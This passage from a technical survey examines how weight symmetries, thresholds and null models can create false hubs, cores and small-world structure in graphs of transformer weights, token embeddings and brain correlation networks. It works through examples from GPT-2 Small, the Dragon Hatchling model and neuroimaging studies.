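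Whether the trade works depends on the activation function. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, lists the pairs of matrices that allow it. The list includes neurons with ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, because scaling a positive input by $c$ scales the output by $c$. GELU neurons are not on the list, so the trade does not apply to the MLPs of GPT-2 Small, which use GELU.

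GPT-2 Small's neuron strengths can still change in another way without affecting the model's output. Its layer normalisation multiplies each dimension of the residual stream by a learned gain and adds a learned offset before the neurons receive it. Wolanowsky and colleagues point out that one can multiply a dimension's gain and offset by some number and divide all the weights applied to that dimension by the same number. This can remove most of the input strength of a neuron that takes its input mainly from that dimension, while barely changing that of a neuron that relies on others. Multiplying the gains into the weights before measuring anything removes this ambiguity.

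Attention heads have even more freedom. A head's query and key matrices affect the model only through the product $W_Q^\top W_K$, and its value and output matrices only through $W_O W_V$. In GPT-2 Small, one can therefore pick any invertible 64-by-64 matrix $G$ and replace

$$W_Q \to G W_Q, \qquad W_K \to (G^\top)^{-1} W_K$$

without changing any attention score, provided that the biases get the same treatment. A second matrix can do the same for the values and outputs. Doubling the query matrix and halving the key matrix is the simplest case.

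Training leads to particular weights, so the values of $c$ in real models may not be arbitrary. The sizes of the weights seem to reflect how training went. Kim rescaled the matrix pairs of a 124-million-parameter model partway through training, which barely changed its prediction error at that point. After further training, its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 3.78 higher than that of an unaltered copy. Kim also proves that standard training algorithms do not keep two equivalent models equivalent. Strength therefore depends partly on the starting weights and the training algorithm, as well as on what the model has learned to do.

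A researcher could instead adopt a convention. Kim rescales each pair of matrices until both are the same size, measured by the square root of the sum of each matrix's squared entries, and only one rescaling does this. This fixes the balance between whole matrices but not between each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. Comparing neurons by strength would require applying the same convention to each neuron separately.

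### Rotating the residual stream

Elhage and colleagues' observation that one can rotate the residual stream without changing the model's behaviour also has an exact form. Let $R$ be a rotation of the stream. Rotate the token vectors, and change every matrix that writes to the stream and every matrix that reads from it as follows:

$$x \to Rx, \qquad W_{\text{write}} \to R\,W_{\text{write}}, \qquad W_{\text{read}} \to W_{\text{read}}R^\top .$$

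Every part of the model now reads $W_{\text{read}}R^\top R x = W_{\text{read}}x$, the same value as before. Each part's output is rotated to match the rest of the stream, and the final conversion into token scores undoes the rotation.

The normalisation steps between the parts must commute with the rotation. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proves the result for RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its length. Rotation preserves length, so rotating before or after normalising gives the same vector. Learned gains would break this because they scale each dimension differently, so they must first be folded into the reading matrices.

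The layer normalisation in GPT-2 Small also subtracts the mean of the 768 numbers. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this singles out the direction in which all the numbers are equal, so an arbitrary rotation no longer works. Ashkboos and colleagues first convert the model by subtracting the mean from the token vectors and from everything the layers write, so the normalisation has no mean left to remove. The converted model computes the same function, and any rotation then works.

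Rotation can change a neuron's degree as well as its strength. A neuron that reads from a single dimension with a weight of 1 has one input edge and an input strength of 1. A suitable rotation spreads that weight evenly over all 768 dimensions, at 0.036 each, which gives the neuron 768 input edges and an input strength of 27.7. Deleting all weights below 0.05 would keep the neuron's one input edge before the rotation but remove all 768 edges after it.

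The residual dimensions are affected in the same way. Ashkboos and colleagues choose rotations that concentrate the signal in some dimensions, then delete the others. Llama-2 70B kept 99% of its performance on a range of tasks after they removed up to 25% of its parameters. Before the deletion, the rotated model gives the same answers as the original, even though a few of its dimensions carry much of the signal and might look like hubs.

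### What survives

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, note that rotating the input side of a weight matrix preserves the length of every neuron's weight vector, the angles between these vectors, and the matrix's singular values, which measure how much it stretches its input in different directions. Length here means Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. A rotation does not preserve the sum of the absolute weights.

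A quantity has to combine the input and output weights if it is also to stay the same when changes to the two offset each other. In the table, the gains are treated as already part of the weights, and the size of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

| Quantity | After trading weight between input and output | After rotating the stream |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of a neuron's absolute weights | Changes | Changes |
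| Length of a neuron's input or output vector | Changes | Same |
| Product of those two lengths | Same | Same |
| Entries of a head's $W_Q^\top W_K$ or $W_O W_V$ | Same | Change |
| Singular values of those two matrices | Same | Same |
| Size of a later head's $W_Q^\top W_K$ times an earlier head's $W_O W_V$ | Same | Same |

The quantity in the last row could serve as the weight of an edge between two heads, and it is close to the composition scores that some researchers use. It works because the earlier head's product ends in a rotation that the later head's product begins by undoing. For two neurons, the cosine of the angle between the earlier one's output vector and the later one's input vector also stays the same under both changes, but it ignores how strongly either neuron acts.

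*Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) shows that, under mild conditions, the two products of each head fully characterise what an attention layer computes. But the products are larger than the matrices they are made from. In GPT-2 Small, a head's query and key matrices have 98,304 entries in total, and their product has 589,824.

Wolanowsky and colleagues put these products on the edges in one version of their graph. They prove that two models then have the same graph exactly when changes from a certain list can turn one model into the other. The list includes the $G$ matrices and any reordering of heads or neurons. They acknowledge that it is incomplete. It leaves out the trade between gains and weights, and it allows reordering the residual dimensions but not rotating them. So two models that behave identically can still have different graphs, with different strengths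 at the residual nodes.

Even a product that survives every such change shows only that one component could influence another. A model's features have to share the residual stream's limited dimensions, so the weights between them overlap. The Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of articles on interpretability, calls the suspected result "interference weights", which are connections between components that are irrelevant or even harmful to the model's behaviour. A component with many large connections of this kind would look like a hub in the weight graph even if it didn't help move information between other components.

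## Weight graphs after thresholding

Every MLP neuron in the complete weight graph has the same degree, so ranking neurons by degree requires a threshold. Testolin, Piccolini and Suweis (2018), in *Deep learning systems as complex networks*, applied one to a deep belief network, an older kind of neural network that learns to reproduce its inputs one layer at a time. The network had about 1.6 million weights and was trained on images of handwritten digits. Without a threshold, they note, its structure would be a trivial "all nodes connected to all nodes". They deleted weights below 0.1 and got much the same results with four other cut-offs between 0.01 and 0.2.

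The results were mixed. Testolin and colleagues grouped the neurons by the image patterns they respond to and compared the groups. Groups with a higher average degree had a higher average strength in the first layer (a correlation of 0.56) but a lower one in the second (−0.71), and Testolin and colleagues concede that "a clear emergent pattern is missing". Strength also did not reliably indicate a neuron's role. In the last layer, many neurons had weights that added up to between −8 and −10, and these were "dead units" with identical response patterns.

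### How a cut-off turns scale into hubs

A cut-off can create hubs in a network of random weights. Suppose neurons A and B each have 768 input weights, as in GPT-2 Small, drawn independently from Gaussian distributions with a mean of zero. The standard deviation is 1 for A and 1.5 for B. If a researcher keeps only weights with an absolute value above $t$, a neuron with standard deviation $\sigma$ keeps on average

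$$k(\sigma) = 768 \times 2\left[1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{t}{\sigma}\right)\right]$$

edges, where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard Gaussian distribution that lies below $x$. With a cut-off of 3, a weight of neuron A has to be three standard deviations from zero to survive, and only 0.27% are. A weight of neuron B has to be only two standard deviations from zero, and 4.6% are. A keeps about 2 edges and B about 35, so a 1.5-fold difference in scale has become a 17-fold difference in degree.

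| Cut-off | Edges of neuron A | Edges of neuron B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 768 | 768 | 1 |
| 1 | 244 | 388 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 35 | 140 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 35 | 17 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 5.9 | 121 |

The effect grows with the cut-off because the tails of a Gaussian distribution thin out very quickly, so the sparsest graphs exaggerate differences in scale the most. If a tenth of a layer's neurons are like B and the rest are like A, that tenth has 65% of the edges at a cut-off of 3. When scales vary more widely, degrees can range from almost zero to hundreds, producing a heavy-tailed distribution in which most nodes have few edges and a few have very many.

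Differences in scale between nodes can also make a graph appear to have a core. In a large undirected graph, suppose a tenth of the nodes have a scale of 1.5 and the rest have a scale of 1. The weight between two nodes is drawn from a Gaussian with mean zero and a standard deviation equal to the product of their scales. A cut-off of 3 on the absolute weight then keeps 18% of the possible edges among the large-scale nodes, 4.6% between the two groups, and 0.27% among the small-scale nodes. A drawing of this graph would show a dense centre and a sparse periphery.

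Comparing the graph with degree-preserving rewirings would show that the core is false. Random graphs with the same degrees have about 27% of the possible edges among the large-scale nodes, so the core is less dense than its degrees predict. The comparison could not detect the false hubs, because rewiring preserves their degrees.

Real models have such differences in scale from the start. *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions* (2026) fits a curve to the absolute values in each weight matrix. In models initialised with Gaussian weights, the curve has the same shape for every matrix, but its scale varies because the initialisation recipe differs between components. A single cut-off for the whole model could therefore produce hubs before any training. After training, a neuron's scale may also reflect an arbitrary rescaling between its input and output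 weights that leaves the model's behaviour unchanged.

### The Dragon Hatchling

In *The Dragon Hatchling*, Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues (2025) report heavy-tailed degrees and a core in a thresholded graph. The graph comes from a language model they designed, related to the transformer, that they hoped would work more like a brain. The version they analysed has 24 million parameters and 32,768 neurons. All eight of its layers use the same weights, so a signal can leave a neuron in one layer and return to it in a later one. A graph of these neurons can therefore contain loops, unlike a graph of transformer heads.

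The neurons communicate through a space of 256 dimensions. Each neuron has a vector $e_j$ with which it writes to the space and a vector $d_i$ with which it reads from it, and the weight of the edge from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$ is

$$G_{ij} = d_i \cdot e_j .$$

Rotating the 256 dimensions leaves these products unchanged, so this graph avoids the problem that rotation causes for the dimensions of a residual stream.

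With so few dimensions, even unrelated neurons have products that differ from zero. Kosowski and colleagues expected this noise to look Gaussian and the meaningful connections to be unusually large positive values. In a block of the matrix covering 8,192 neurons, they found that the positive tail rose above the noise at about 1.2. That cut-off leaves 46,820 edges, which is about 0.07% of those possible and an average of 5.7 outgoing edges per neuron. Both incoming and outgoing degrees have heavy tails that resemble a power law, and the graph, when drawn, seems to have a core and a periphery.

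The evidence is stronger for communities than for hubs or a core. Kosowski and colleagues compared the block's modularity over a range of cut-offs with that of random graphs and of random matrices built from the same kind of low-dimensional product. The trained block's modularity peaked at a cut-off of about 1.0 and stayed almost constant until the graph had more than a million edges. Both baselines' modularity quickly dropped to zero over this range, so neither sparsity nor the 256-dimensional bottleneck can explain the communities.

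The paper describes no such baseline for the degrees or the core-periphery drawing. If the vectors pointed in random directions, the standard deviation of $d_i \cdot e_j$ would be proportional to the length of $d_i$ times the length of $e_j$, the same product of scales that produced the false core above. A few neurons with long vectors would then have many noisy edges above 1.2 and would look like a core. The paper finds that outgoing degrees are more concentrated than incoming ones, but this could mean only that the writing vectors vary less in length than the reading vectors. One could test this by replacing each vector with a random one of the same length and applying the cut-off again.

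The finding is also based on limited evidence. Kosowski and colleagues trained five models, and in each of them 12 of the 16 blocks had the expected distribution of weights. The degrees and the drawing come from only one block of one model, which they chose as representative. Even if that block does have a core-periphery pattern, this would not show that the other neurons communicate through the core.

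### Graphs of token embeddings

A heavy tail can appear even when every node has the same scale. Hu (2026), in *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, built graphs from the input embeddings of six open language models with 8 to 21 billion parameters. An input embedding is the learned vector that represents a token before the first layer. The nodes are the tokens in a model's vocabulary, between 128,000 and 201,000 of them, and two tokens share an edge if the cosine similarity of their embeddings,

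$$s_{ij} = \frac{e_i \cdot e_j}{\lVert e_i \rVert\, \lVert e_j \rVert},$$

exceeds a cut-off. Dividing by the lengths means that a token cannot become a hub just by having a long vector. Rotating the embeddings does not change the graph either.

Hu tried cut-offs from 0.05 to 0.95 and used as a reference the value at which the average token has one neighbour, which is where a single large component starts to form in a random graph. For the main analysis, Hu used a slightly lower cut-off for each model, giving an average degree between 1.4 and 2.6. The degree distributions at these cut-offs have heavy tails, and the number of tokens with degree $k$ falls roughly as $k^{-2.19}$. Networks with power laws like this are often called scale-free, and researchers have also found them in word co-occurrence graphs.

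To test whether the tail depended on learning, Hu replaced the embeddings with random vectors from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance, and chose a cut-off that gave the same number of edges. The random graphs had a comparable heavy tail. Hu attributes this to hubness, a general property of high-dimensional data in which a few points are close neighbours of very many others. This can happen when the vectors share a common direction, because those most closely aligned with it are similar to much of the vocabulary.

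The hubs are mostly closing brackets, semicolons and quotation marks joined to line breaks. In every model, at least 99 of the 100 tokens with the highest degree contain no letter or digit.

The models' graphs did differ from those of random embeddings in how fragmented they were. Hu's second null model shuffles the values in each embedding dimension among the tokens, which preserves the values in each dimension but breaks the relationships between dimensions.

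| Embeddings | Share of tokens in the largest connected component |
|---|---|
| Trained models | 2–13% |
| Gaussian with the same mean and covariance | 17–55% |
| Each dimension shuffled separately | 36–83% |

A similar share of tokens had at least one neighbour in all three cases, but in the trained models the linked tokens formed many small clusters. Some of these clusters exist only because the vocabulary contains several versions of the same string, such as a word with and without a capital letter or a leading space. Between 26% and 42% of the edges join such versions. But when Hu merged all versions of a string into one node, the largest component still held only 2.9% to 11.9% of the nodes, compared with 22% to 63% for the Gaussian embeddings.

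The Gaussian comparison is more reliable than shuffling each dimension separately, because the result of shuffling depends on the choice of axes, which is arbitrary. If the embeddings were first rotated so that their dimensions were uncorrelated, the trained model's graph would stay the same, but shuffling would preserve the covariance and could give quite different figures.

At Hu's cut-off, most tokens have no path to one another, which is nearly the opposite of what a connective core would produce. Generated text also rarely follows the graph's edges. Hu found that between 0.07% and 9.1% of pairs of consecutive tokens were neighbours in the graph, depending on the model. In five of the six models, this share was lower than for the same tokens in random order. A token with high betweenness in this graph therefore need not lie on any path that generated text follows.

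### Edge lengths instead of a cut-off

Another way to make large weights count for more is to treat them as short distances. *Neuron-Based Multifractal Analysis of Neuron Interaction Dynamics in Large Models* (Xiao, Ping and colleagues, 2024) does this with Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers saved copies throughout training. An edge with weight $w$ has length $1/|w|$, and a neuron's "weighted degree" is the average distance to the neurons it connects to. As the 1.4-billion-parameter model trained, these averages fell and their distribution developed a heavier tail, which Xiao and colleagues interpret as a sign of self-organisation. The same did not happen in the 14-million-parameter model.

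The main comparison is with the untrained model, so growth in the weights could explain part of the change. Doubling all the weights would halve the length $1/|w|$ of every edge without any reorganisation, and uneven growth could also change the shape of the distribution. The average is also sensitive to very small weights, since an edge with a weight of 0.001 has a length of 1,000. Finally, the graphs contain a random sample of 64 neurons per layer. In a layer of 2,048, each sampled neuron keeps about 3% of its connections, so a hub with 35 strong edges would keep about one of them.

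### What each null model preserves

Whether neuron B counts as a hub depends on the null model. A freshly initialised model might give both neurons weights with a standard deviation of 1, and each would then keep about 2 edges at a cut-off of 3. Against that baseline, B's 35 edges look like a large effect of training. Shuffling all 1,536 weights between the two neurons would give each about 18 or 19 edges, with a standard deviation of about 3, so B would still stand out. A null model that draws new random weights but preserves each neuron's scale would also give B about 35 edges, so B would no longer count as a hub.

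| Null model | What it preserves | What could still explain a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Freshly initialised model | The architecture and the initial scales | Any growth in the weights |
| Weights shuffled within a matrix | Every value in the matrix | Some neurons having larger weights than others |
| Random weights with matched row and column scales | The typical size of each node's weights | The arrangement of large weights, or a few very large ones |
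| Preserved node strength | The sum of each node's weights | The units in which the weights are measured |
| Random rotation of one component relative to another | The singular values of both components | How well the two components line up |

Shuffling, which Filan and colleagues used to test for clusters, is too easy to pass as a test for hubs because it evens out the neurons' scales. Matching the scales of both rows and columns is stricter. The row of a weight matrix contains one neuron's input weights, and a column contains all the weights applied to one residual dimension. A researcher can draw each new weight as

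$$w_{ij} = r_i\, c_j\, z_{ij},$$

where $z_{ij}$ is a standard Gaussian number and the factors $r_i$ and $c_j$ are chosen to match the scale of each row and column. The trained and random matrices then go through the same cut-off. Neurons that still have unusually many edges must have weights that are large in a few places rather than large overall.

The standard null model for preserving node strength treats a weight of 5 as five separate edges and reconnects them at random. Weights that are not whole numbers must first be multiplied by some large number $A$ and rounded. *Scale invariance and statistical significance in complex weighted networks* (Silva, Kojaku and colleagues, 2025) shows that the result depends on $A$. For measures such as weighted clustering, the spread of the null model is proportional to $1/\sqrt{A}$. Multiplying the weights by 100 therefore makes the spread ten times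 smaller, and with a large enough $A$ almost any difference becomes statistically significant. A transformer's weights have no natural unit, so there is no correct value of $A$.

Silva and colleagues recommend randomising in two steps. They first rewire the edges in a way that preserves degrees, then give each edge a random weight whose expected value is

$$\frac{m\, s_i s_j}{W k_i k_j},$$

where $m$ is the number of edges and $W$ is their total weight. This preserves degrees and strengths on average, and the units no longer matter. They tried it on a large collection of real networks, from food webs to phone calls. Clustering was usually higher than the null model predicted, but the highest eigenvector centrality, which measures how strongly a node is linked to other central nodes, almost never was. It mostly reflected node strength.

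For a transformer, it is better to randomise the complete graph before applying the cut-off. If the cut-off is applied first, the two-step method preserves the degrees that the cut-off produced, including those of false hubs. In a complete bipartite graph of inputs and neurons, the first step of the method has nothing to rewire, and the second is much like matching row and column scales.

Random rotation suits graphs of attention heads, in which an edge already combines many weights. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) uses it for GPT-2. The link between an earlier head's writing matrix and a later head's reading matrix is

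$$C = \frac{\lVert W_{\text{read}} W_{\text{write}} \rVert}{\lVert W_{\text{read}} \rVert\, \lVert W_{\text{write}} \rVert},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Dividing by the sizes of the two matrices removes their scale. If one randomly rotates what the earlier head writes, the mean of $C^2$ in a 768-dimensional stream is 1/768 for every pair of heads.

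The spread around that mean varies between pairs because it depends on the singular values of both matrices. A head that writes in only one or two directions will line up with a reader by chance more often than one that spreads its output over 64. A single cut-off on $C$ would therefore favour some heads, much as a single cut-off on weights favours neuron B. The paper avoids this by comparing each pair with random rotations of that pair. For the link from head 7 in layer 4 to head 10 in layer 8, the score was 15.7 standard deviations above the mean for random rotations. To select edges, the paper uses an "empirical null", a baseline estimated from the observed scores. This is probably wise, since trained heads may share some directions for reasons unrelated to communication between a particular pair.

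### Local filters and sweeps

A researcher can correct for scale in the threshold instead of with a null model. Local filters do this by comparing each edge with the other edges of the same node. The simplest one divides a neuron's weights by their standard deviation before applying the cut-off, which leaves A and B with about 2 edges each.

The disparity filter is a common choice in network science. It asks whether an edge takes up a surprisingly large share of its node's strength. If a node with $k$ edges divided its strength among them at random, the chance that a given edge would receive a share of at least $w_{ij}/s_i$ is

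$$\alpha_{ij} = \left(1 - \frac{w_{ij}}{s_i}\right)^{k-1},$$

and the filter keeps the edge if this chance is below a chosen level, such as 0.05. For a node with hundreds of edges, that means keeping those that are at least three times as strong as the node's average edge. Multiplying all of a node's weights by 1.5 does not change any of the shares, so A and B both keep about 13 edges.

But each edge has two ends, and a researcher has to decide whether it must pass at both or only one. Suppose neuron B is in a layer where almost all the other neurons are like A. At each input dimension, B's weights are large compared with those of the other neurons. If passing at one end is enough, B keeps about 85 edges while A still keeps 13, so B is a false hub again. If edges must pass at both ends, B keeps about 13.

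A local filter also changes what counts as a hub. After filtering, hubs are neurons whose weight is concentrated in an unusual number of strong edges. A neuron whose weights are all equally large does not count as a hub, even if it strongly influences many others.

Rubinov and Sporns' advice to try a broad range of cut-offs applies to local filters too. Kosowski and colleagues could show that modularity was stable only because they tried such a range. But sweeping the cut-off cannot replace a null model. Neuron B has more edges than neuron A at every cut-off above zero, so a sweep would make B look like a very robust hub, even though all the weights are random. A sweep is most useful when it is also run on the null model, as in the modularity comparison for the Dragon Hatchling and Hu's measurements of the largest component.

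### Does the model still work without the deleted weights?

If a thresholded graph is supposed to show how a model works, the model should still work when the deleted weights are set to zero. There is reason to doubt that it would, because most of what neurons A and B compute depends on weights that are missing from the graph. At a cut-off of 3, A keeps 2 edges, which account for only 3% of the sum of its squared weights, and B keeps 35, which account for 26%. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the signal that each neuron receives through its remaining edges has a correlation with its original signal of 0.17 for A and 0.51 for B.

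Trained weights may be less evenly spread than Gaussian ones, and then fewer edges could carry more of the signal. Kosowski and colleagues argue that the large values in their matrix contain the signal, but they base the cut-off of 1.2 on the shape of the distribution. Running the model with only those values would test the argument directly. Filan and colleagues avoid this problem because they pruned their image classifiers during training, so the networks could adapt to the missing weights.

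In a related experiment, Hu rotated every token embedding in Qwen3-8B, one of the six models, by about 8 degrees, either in a random direction or away from the token's neighbours in the graph. The random rotations removed 9% of the edges, while the rotations away from neighbours removed 92% and still left the model writing fluently. On two prompts, the texts from the two altered models were indistinguishable in repetitiveness and on Hu's other measures. The model evidently did not depend on most of those edges being above the cut-off, although two prompts can't rule out subtler damage.

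A model may fail without the weights that a thresholded graph leaves out, or it may work just as well after most of the graph's edges are deleted. A good test would set the weights below the threshold to zero and compare the increase in prediction error with the increase from deleting the same number of weights at random. If the model kept working, that would show only that the remaining edges are enough for the test text. To show that the hubs matter, a researcher would also have to disable them and compare the effect with that of disabling other neurons of a similar scale.

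## Small worlds from random data in brain correlation networks

Just as cut-offs on weights can create hubs, cut-offs on correlations can create the clusters that make a graph look like a small world, even when the data come from a randomly wired system. Brain researchers established this after years of reporting small worlds in correlation graphs, which they call functional connectivity networks. Masuda and colleagues explain that researchers use these graphs because correlations are cheaper to obtain than data on physical connections.

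### Why strong correlations close into triangles

If the activity of brain region A has a correlation of 0.8 with that of region B, and B has a correlation of 0.8 with region C, then A and C must have a correlation of at least 0.28. If each signal is written as a vector of its deviations from its mean, the correlation between two signals is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. A correlation of 0.8 means an angle of about 37 degrees, so A and C are at most about 74 degrees apart, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.28.

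The general bound is

$$\rho_{AC} \;\ge\; \rho_{AB}\,\rho_{BC} - \sqrt{(1-\rho_{AB}^2)(1-\rho_{BC}^2)} .$$

It follows from the formula for partial correlation, which Masuda, Sakaki and colleagues (2018), in *Clustering Coefficients for Correlation Networks*, use to correct for this effect:

$$\rho_{AC|B} = \frac{\rho_{AC} - \rho_{AB}\,\rho_{BC}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{AB}^2)(1-\rho_{BC}^2)}} .$$

The partial correlation between A and C given B is the correlation that remains after subtracting what B can explain of each. Like any correlation, it lies between −1 and 1, and setting it to −1 gives the lower bound on the ordinary correlation between A and C. If A and C have nothing in common except B, their partial correlation is zero. If each also has a correlation of 0.8 with B, their ordinary correlation is then 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

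The bound alone rarely guarantees a triangle. With a cut-off of 0.5, a correlation of 0.28 would not count as an edge, and two equal correlations guarantee a positive third only if they exceed about 0.71. The more typical value of 0.64 would pass the cut-off and close the triangle. According to *Inferring network properties from time series using transfer entropy and mutual information*, correlations between a node's neighbours are in practice much higher than the bound.

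Having few measurements per region makes the problem worse. With only three, the vectors of unrelated Gaussian signals lie in a plane, because subtracting the mean removes one of the three dimensions. Correlation depends only on the vectors' directions, so each region is a random point on a circle, and an edge joins two regions whose points are close. Two regions close to a third are often close to each other, so the clustering is about 0.75 at any density up to two thirds. A random graph with a density of 0.1 has a clustering of only about 0.1. *On the use of correlation as a measure of network connectivity* (Zalesky, Fornito and Bullmore, 2012) showed that correlation graphs are inherently more clustered than random graphs.

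### Random wiring that looks like a small world

For unrelated signals, the excess clustering fades as the recordings get longer. Hlinka, Hartman and Paluš (2012), in *Small-world topology of functional connectivity in randomly connected dynamical systems*, showed that it does not fade when the signals come from a randomly connected system. They linked nodes at random and let their activity evolve according to

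$$X_t = A X_{t-1} + e_t ,$$

where $X_t$ lists the activity of all nodes at time $t$, $e_t$ is fresh random noise, and the matrix $A$ contains the links. In some runs each node also carried over part of its own previous activity.

In one example, Hlinka and colleagues used a system of 100 nodes with about 10% of the possible links. They correlated the activity of every pair of nodes over 300 time steps and kept the strongest correlations as links, matching the density of the wiring. Clustering rose from 0.108 in the wiring to 0.236 in the correlation graph, while the mean path length rose only from 2.16 to 2.31. This gives a small-world index of 2.04 for a system with no small-world structure.

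A single short run contains sampling noise, so they also calculated the exact correlations, which a recording of infinite length would give. In this model the covariance matrix is

$$\Sigma = (I - A^2)^{-1} = I + A^2 + A^4 + \dots$$

Each entry of $A^2$ adds up the two-step routes between a pair of nodes, so two nodes become correlated if they receive input from the same third node. A node in the example has about ten neighbours, and its activity reaches all ten at the next step. This tends to correlate all 45 pairs of neighbours, even if no two of them are linked.

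Hlinka and colleagues tried systems of 50, 200 and 500 nodes, with densities from below 1% up to 100% for both the wiring and the correlation graph. For the great majority of settings, all 20 random systems they generated had a small-world index above 1. Some values were in the hundreds, but those graphs were disconnected, and their path length covered only pairs of nodes with a path between them. Among connected graphs, the index reached about 10. Published indices for brain correlation graphs run from about 1.5 to several tens, so a random system could account for many of them.

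The effect was usually weakest when the correlation graph had the same density as the wiring. All links in the main simulations were equally strong, so direct links tended to produce the highest correlations, and the cut-off removed most of the correlations produced by indirect links. But researchers seldom know the right density, and real links differ in strength. When Hlinka and colleagues varied the strengths, some indirect links produced higher correlations than weak direct ones, and the index's minimum rose.

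The model is linear and very simple, and Hlinka and colleagues only conjecture that the result extends to other systems. The bound on correlations, however, holds for any data. *Making Large-Scale Networks from fMRI Data* reports simulations of four kinds of network, some small worlds and some not. In all four, the index calculated from pairwise correlations was much higher than the true one, and it seemed to rise with more observations. Bialonski (2012), in *Inferring complex networks from time series of dynamical systems*, found that sensor spacing and recording length can also produce signs of a small world, whatever the actual interactions are.

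### A core made by one shared signal

Correlations can also create a connective core. Suppose nine brain regions do not communicate but all follow one outside signal, such as a person's changing alertness. Three regions correlate with this signal at 0.8 and the other six at 0.4. The correlation between any two regions is the product of their correlations with the signal.

| Pair of regions | Correlation |
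|---|---|
| Both follow the signal closely | 0.64 |
| One closely, one loosely | 0.32 |
| Both loosely | 0.16 |

A cut-off of 0.25 links the three close followers to each other and to the other six regions, but leaves those six unlinked to one another. This is the ideal core-periphery pattern. The three regions have every possible internal edge and all of the graph's betweenness, so their knotty-centrality is 1, the highest possible score, even though nothing passes through them.

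Shanahan and Wildie's comparison with random graphs would reveal the problem in this case. No other graph has the same degrees, so every rewired copy is identical to the original and the ratio of their scores is exactly 1. Rewiring is much less reliable as a test of clustering.

### Three null models for the same brains

Hosseini and Kesler (2013), in *Influence of Choice of Null Network on Small-World Parameters*, compared three null models using brain scans of 31 healthy children and adolescents and 28 who had survived acute lymphoblastic leukaemia. The nodes were 90 brain regions. An edge joined two regions whose volumes were correlated across the people in a group, so each group had one graph. They used edge densities from 0.22, the lowest at which neither graph split into disconnected parts, to 0.5.

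Degree-preserving rewiring ignores whether any set of measurements could have produced the graphs it creates. The rewired graphs therefore lose the triangles that correlations create automatically, along with any that reflect something about the brain. Their clustering is too low, so the small-world index, which divides by it, is too high. Hlinka and colleagues found the same in their random systems, where using rewired graphs for comparison reduced the false small-world effect but did not remove it.

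Another option is to generate random covariance matrices whose entries have the same distribution as those of the real matrix, then turn them into graphs of the same density. These graphs keep the automatic triangles, and the index fell below 1.2. But their degrees differ from the real graph's, which distorts the comparison of path lengths.

Hosseini and Kesler also shuffled each person's volumes among the 90 regions and processed the shuffled data in the same way as the real data. Shuffling changed the distribution of the correlations. Since strong correlations create more triangles than weak ones, the null graphs had the wrong amount of automatic clustering, even though shuffling seems the most natural way to build a null model.

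With all three null models, the index was above 1 for both groups, and clustering and the index were higher in the healthy group. Whether the group differences were significant depended on the null model. Each p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if people's group labels were random. By convention, values below 0.05 count as significant.

| Null model | Clustering, all densities | Index, all densities | Index, densities 0.22 to 0.30 |
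|---|---|---|---|
| Degree-preserving rewiring | 0.046 | 0.056 | 0.058 |
| Matched covariance | 0.151 | 0.076 | 0.047 |
| Correlation of shuffled data | 0.371 | 0.247 | 0.127 |

The difference in raw clustering between the groups had a p-value of 0.164, so the significant result depended on dividing by the clustering of the null model's rewired graphs. Rewired graphs keep each group's degrees, and Hosseini and Kesler found that they were more clustered when the degrees were more skewed towards high values. A difference in degrees between the groups could therefore have appeared as a difference in relative clustering.

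At some densities, the choice of null model even determined which group seemed to have longer paths. Relative to the null graphs, the leukaemia survivors had longer paths than the other group at low densities and shorter paths at high ones, but the switch came at a lower density with rewiring than with the other two null models. Hosseini and Kesler conclude that there is no gold-standard null model. A better one would have to preserve both the distribution of correlations and the degrees, and none of the three does.

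### Counting thresholds as participants

One graph per group is too little data for an ordinary statistical test. Some researchers got around this by thresholding the graph at many levels and treating each result as a separate measurement. Langer, Pedroni and Jäncke (2013) showed how this can go wrong in *The Problem of Thresholding in Small-World Network Analysis*. They used recordings of electrical brain activity (EEG) from 25 students who scored high on a reasoning test and 34 who scored low. They averaged the connections within each group and applied cut-offs between 0.65 and 0.99.

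| Number of cut-offs | p-value for the difference in clustering | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.078 | 0.42 |
| 15 | 0.004 | 0.46 |
| 35 | 0.00003 | 0.47 |

The data were the same each time, and the effect size hardly changed. The p-value fell because the test treated overlapping graphs as independent evidence.

Langer and colleagues then gave 60 simulated people random values for 84 regions and split the people into two equal groups. When the researchers tested 50 cut-offs in each of three ranges, the groups differed significantly in every range. The first group was more clustered than the second at cut-offs of 0.86 to 0.91, and less clustered at 0.50 to 0.54.

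A valid test randomly reassigns people to the groups many times and checks how often the difference is at least as large as the observed one. With 1,000 reassignments, the simulated groups no longer differed significantly (p = 0.46 for clustering and 0.88 for path length). The difference between the students remained significant (p < 0.001 for clustering). It was also present when each student had a separate graph, which is the better method if the data allow it.

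### What each kind of threshold costs

The remaining difference between the students may come from the number of edges in their graphs rather than the organisation of their brains. Langer and colleagues used an absolute cut-off of 0.85, and the high-scoring group had more edges, which could explain its higher clustering and shorter paths.

Fixing the density instead creates a different problem. Ninety regions form 4,005 pairs. Suppose 1,200 of these pairs have correlations above 0.5 in one group and 600 do in another. An absolute cut-off of 0.5 gives densities of 30% and 15%, and even random graphs with these densities would differ twofold in clustering. Fixing both densities at 30% removes that difference, but the second graph must then include 600 pairs with correlations below 0.5. In a sample of 28 people, a correlation below about 0.37 is not significantly different from zero, so some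 of the added edges could be noise. Noisy edges tend to be distributed more randomly, so the group with weaker correlations may seem to have less organised brains.

Neither threshold can separate how strong the correlations are from how they are arranged. Reporting each group's average correlation alongside the graph measures would at least show whether strength alone could explain a difference between the groups.

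### Remedies and their limits

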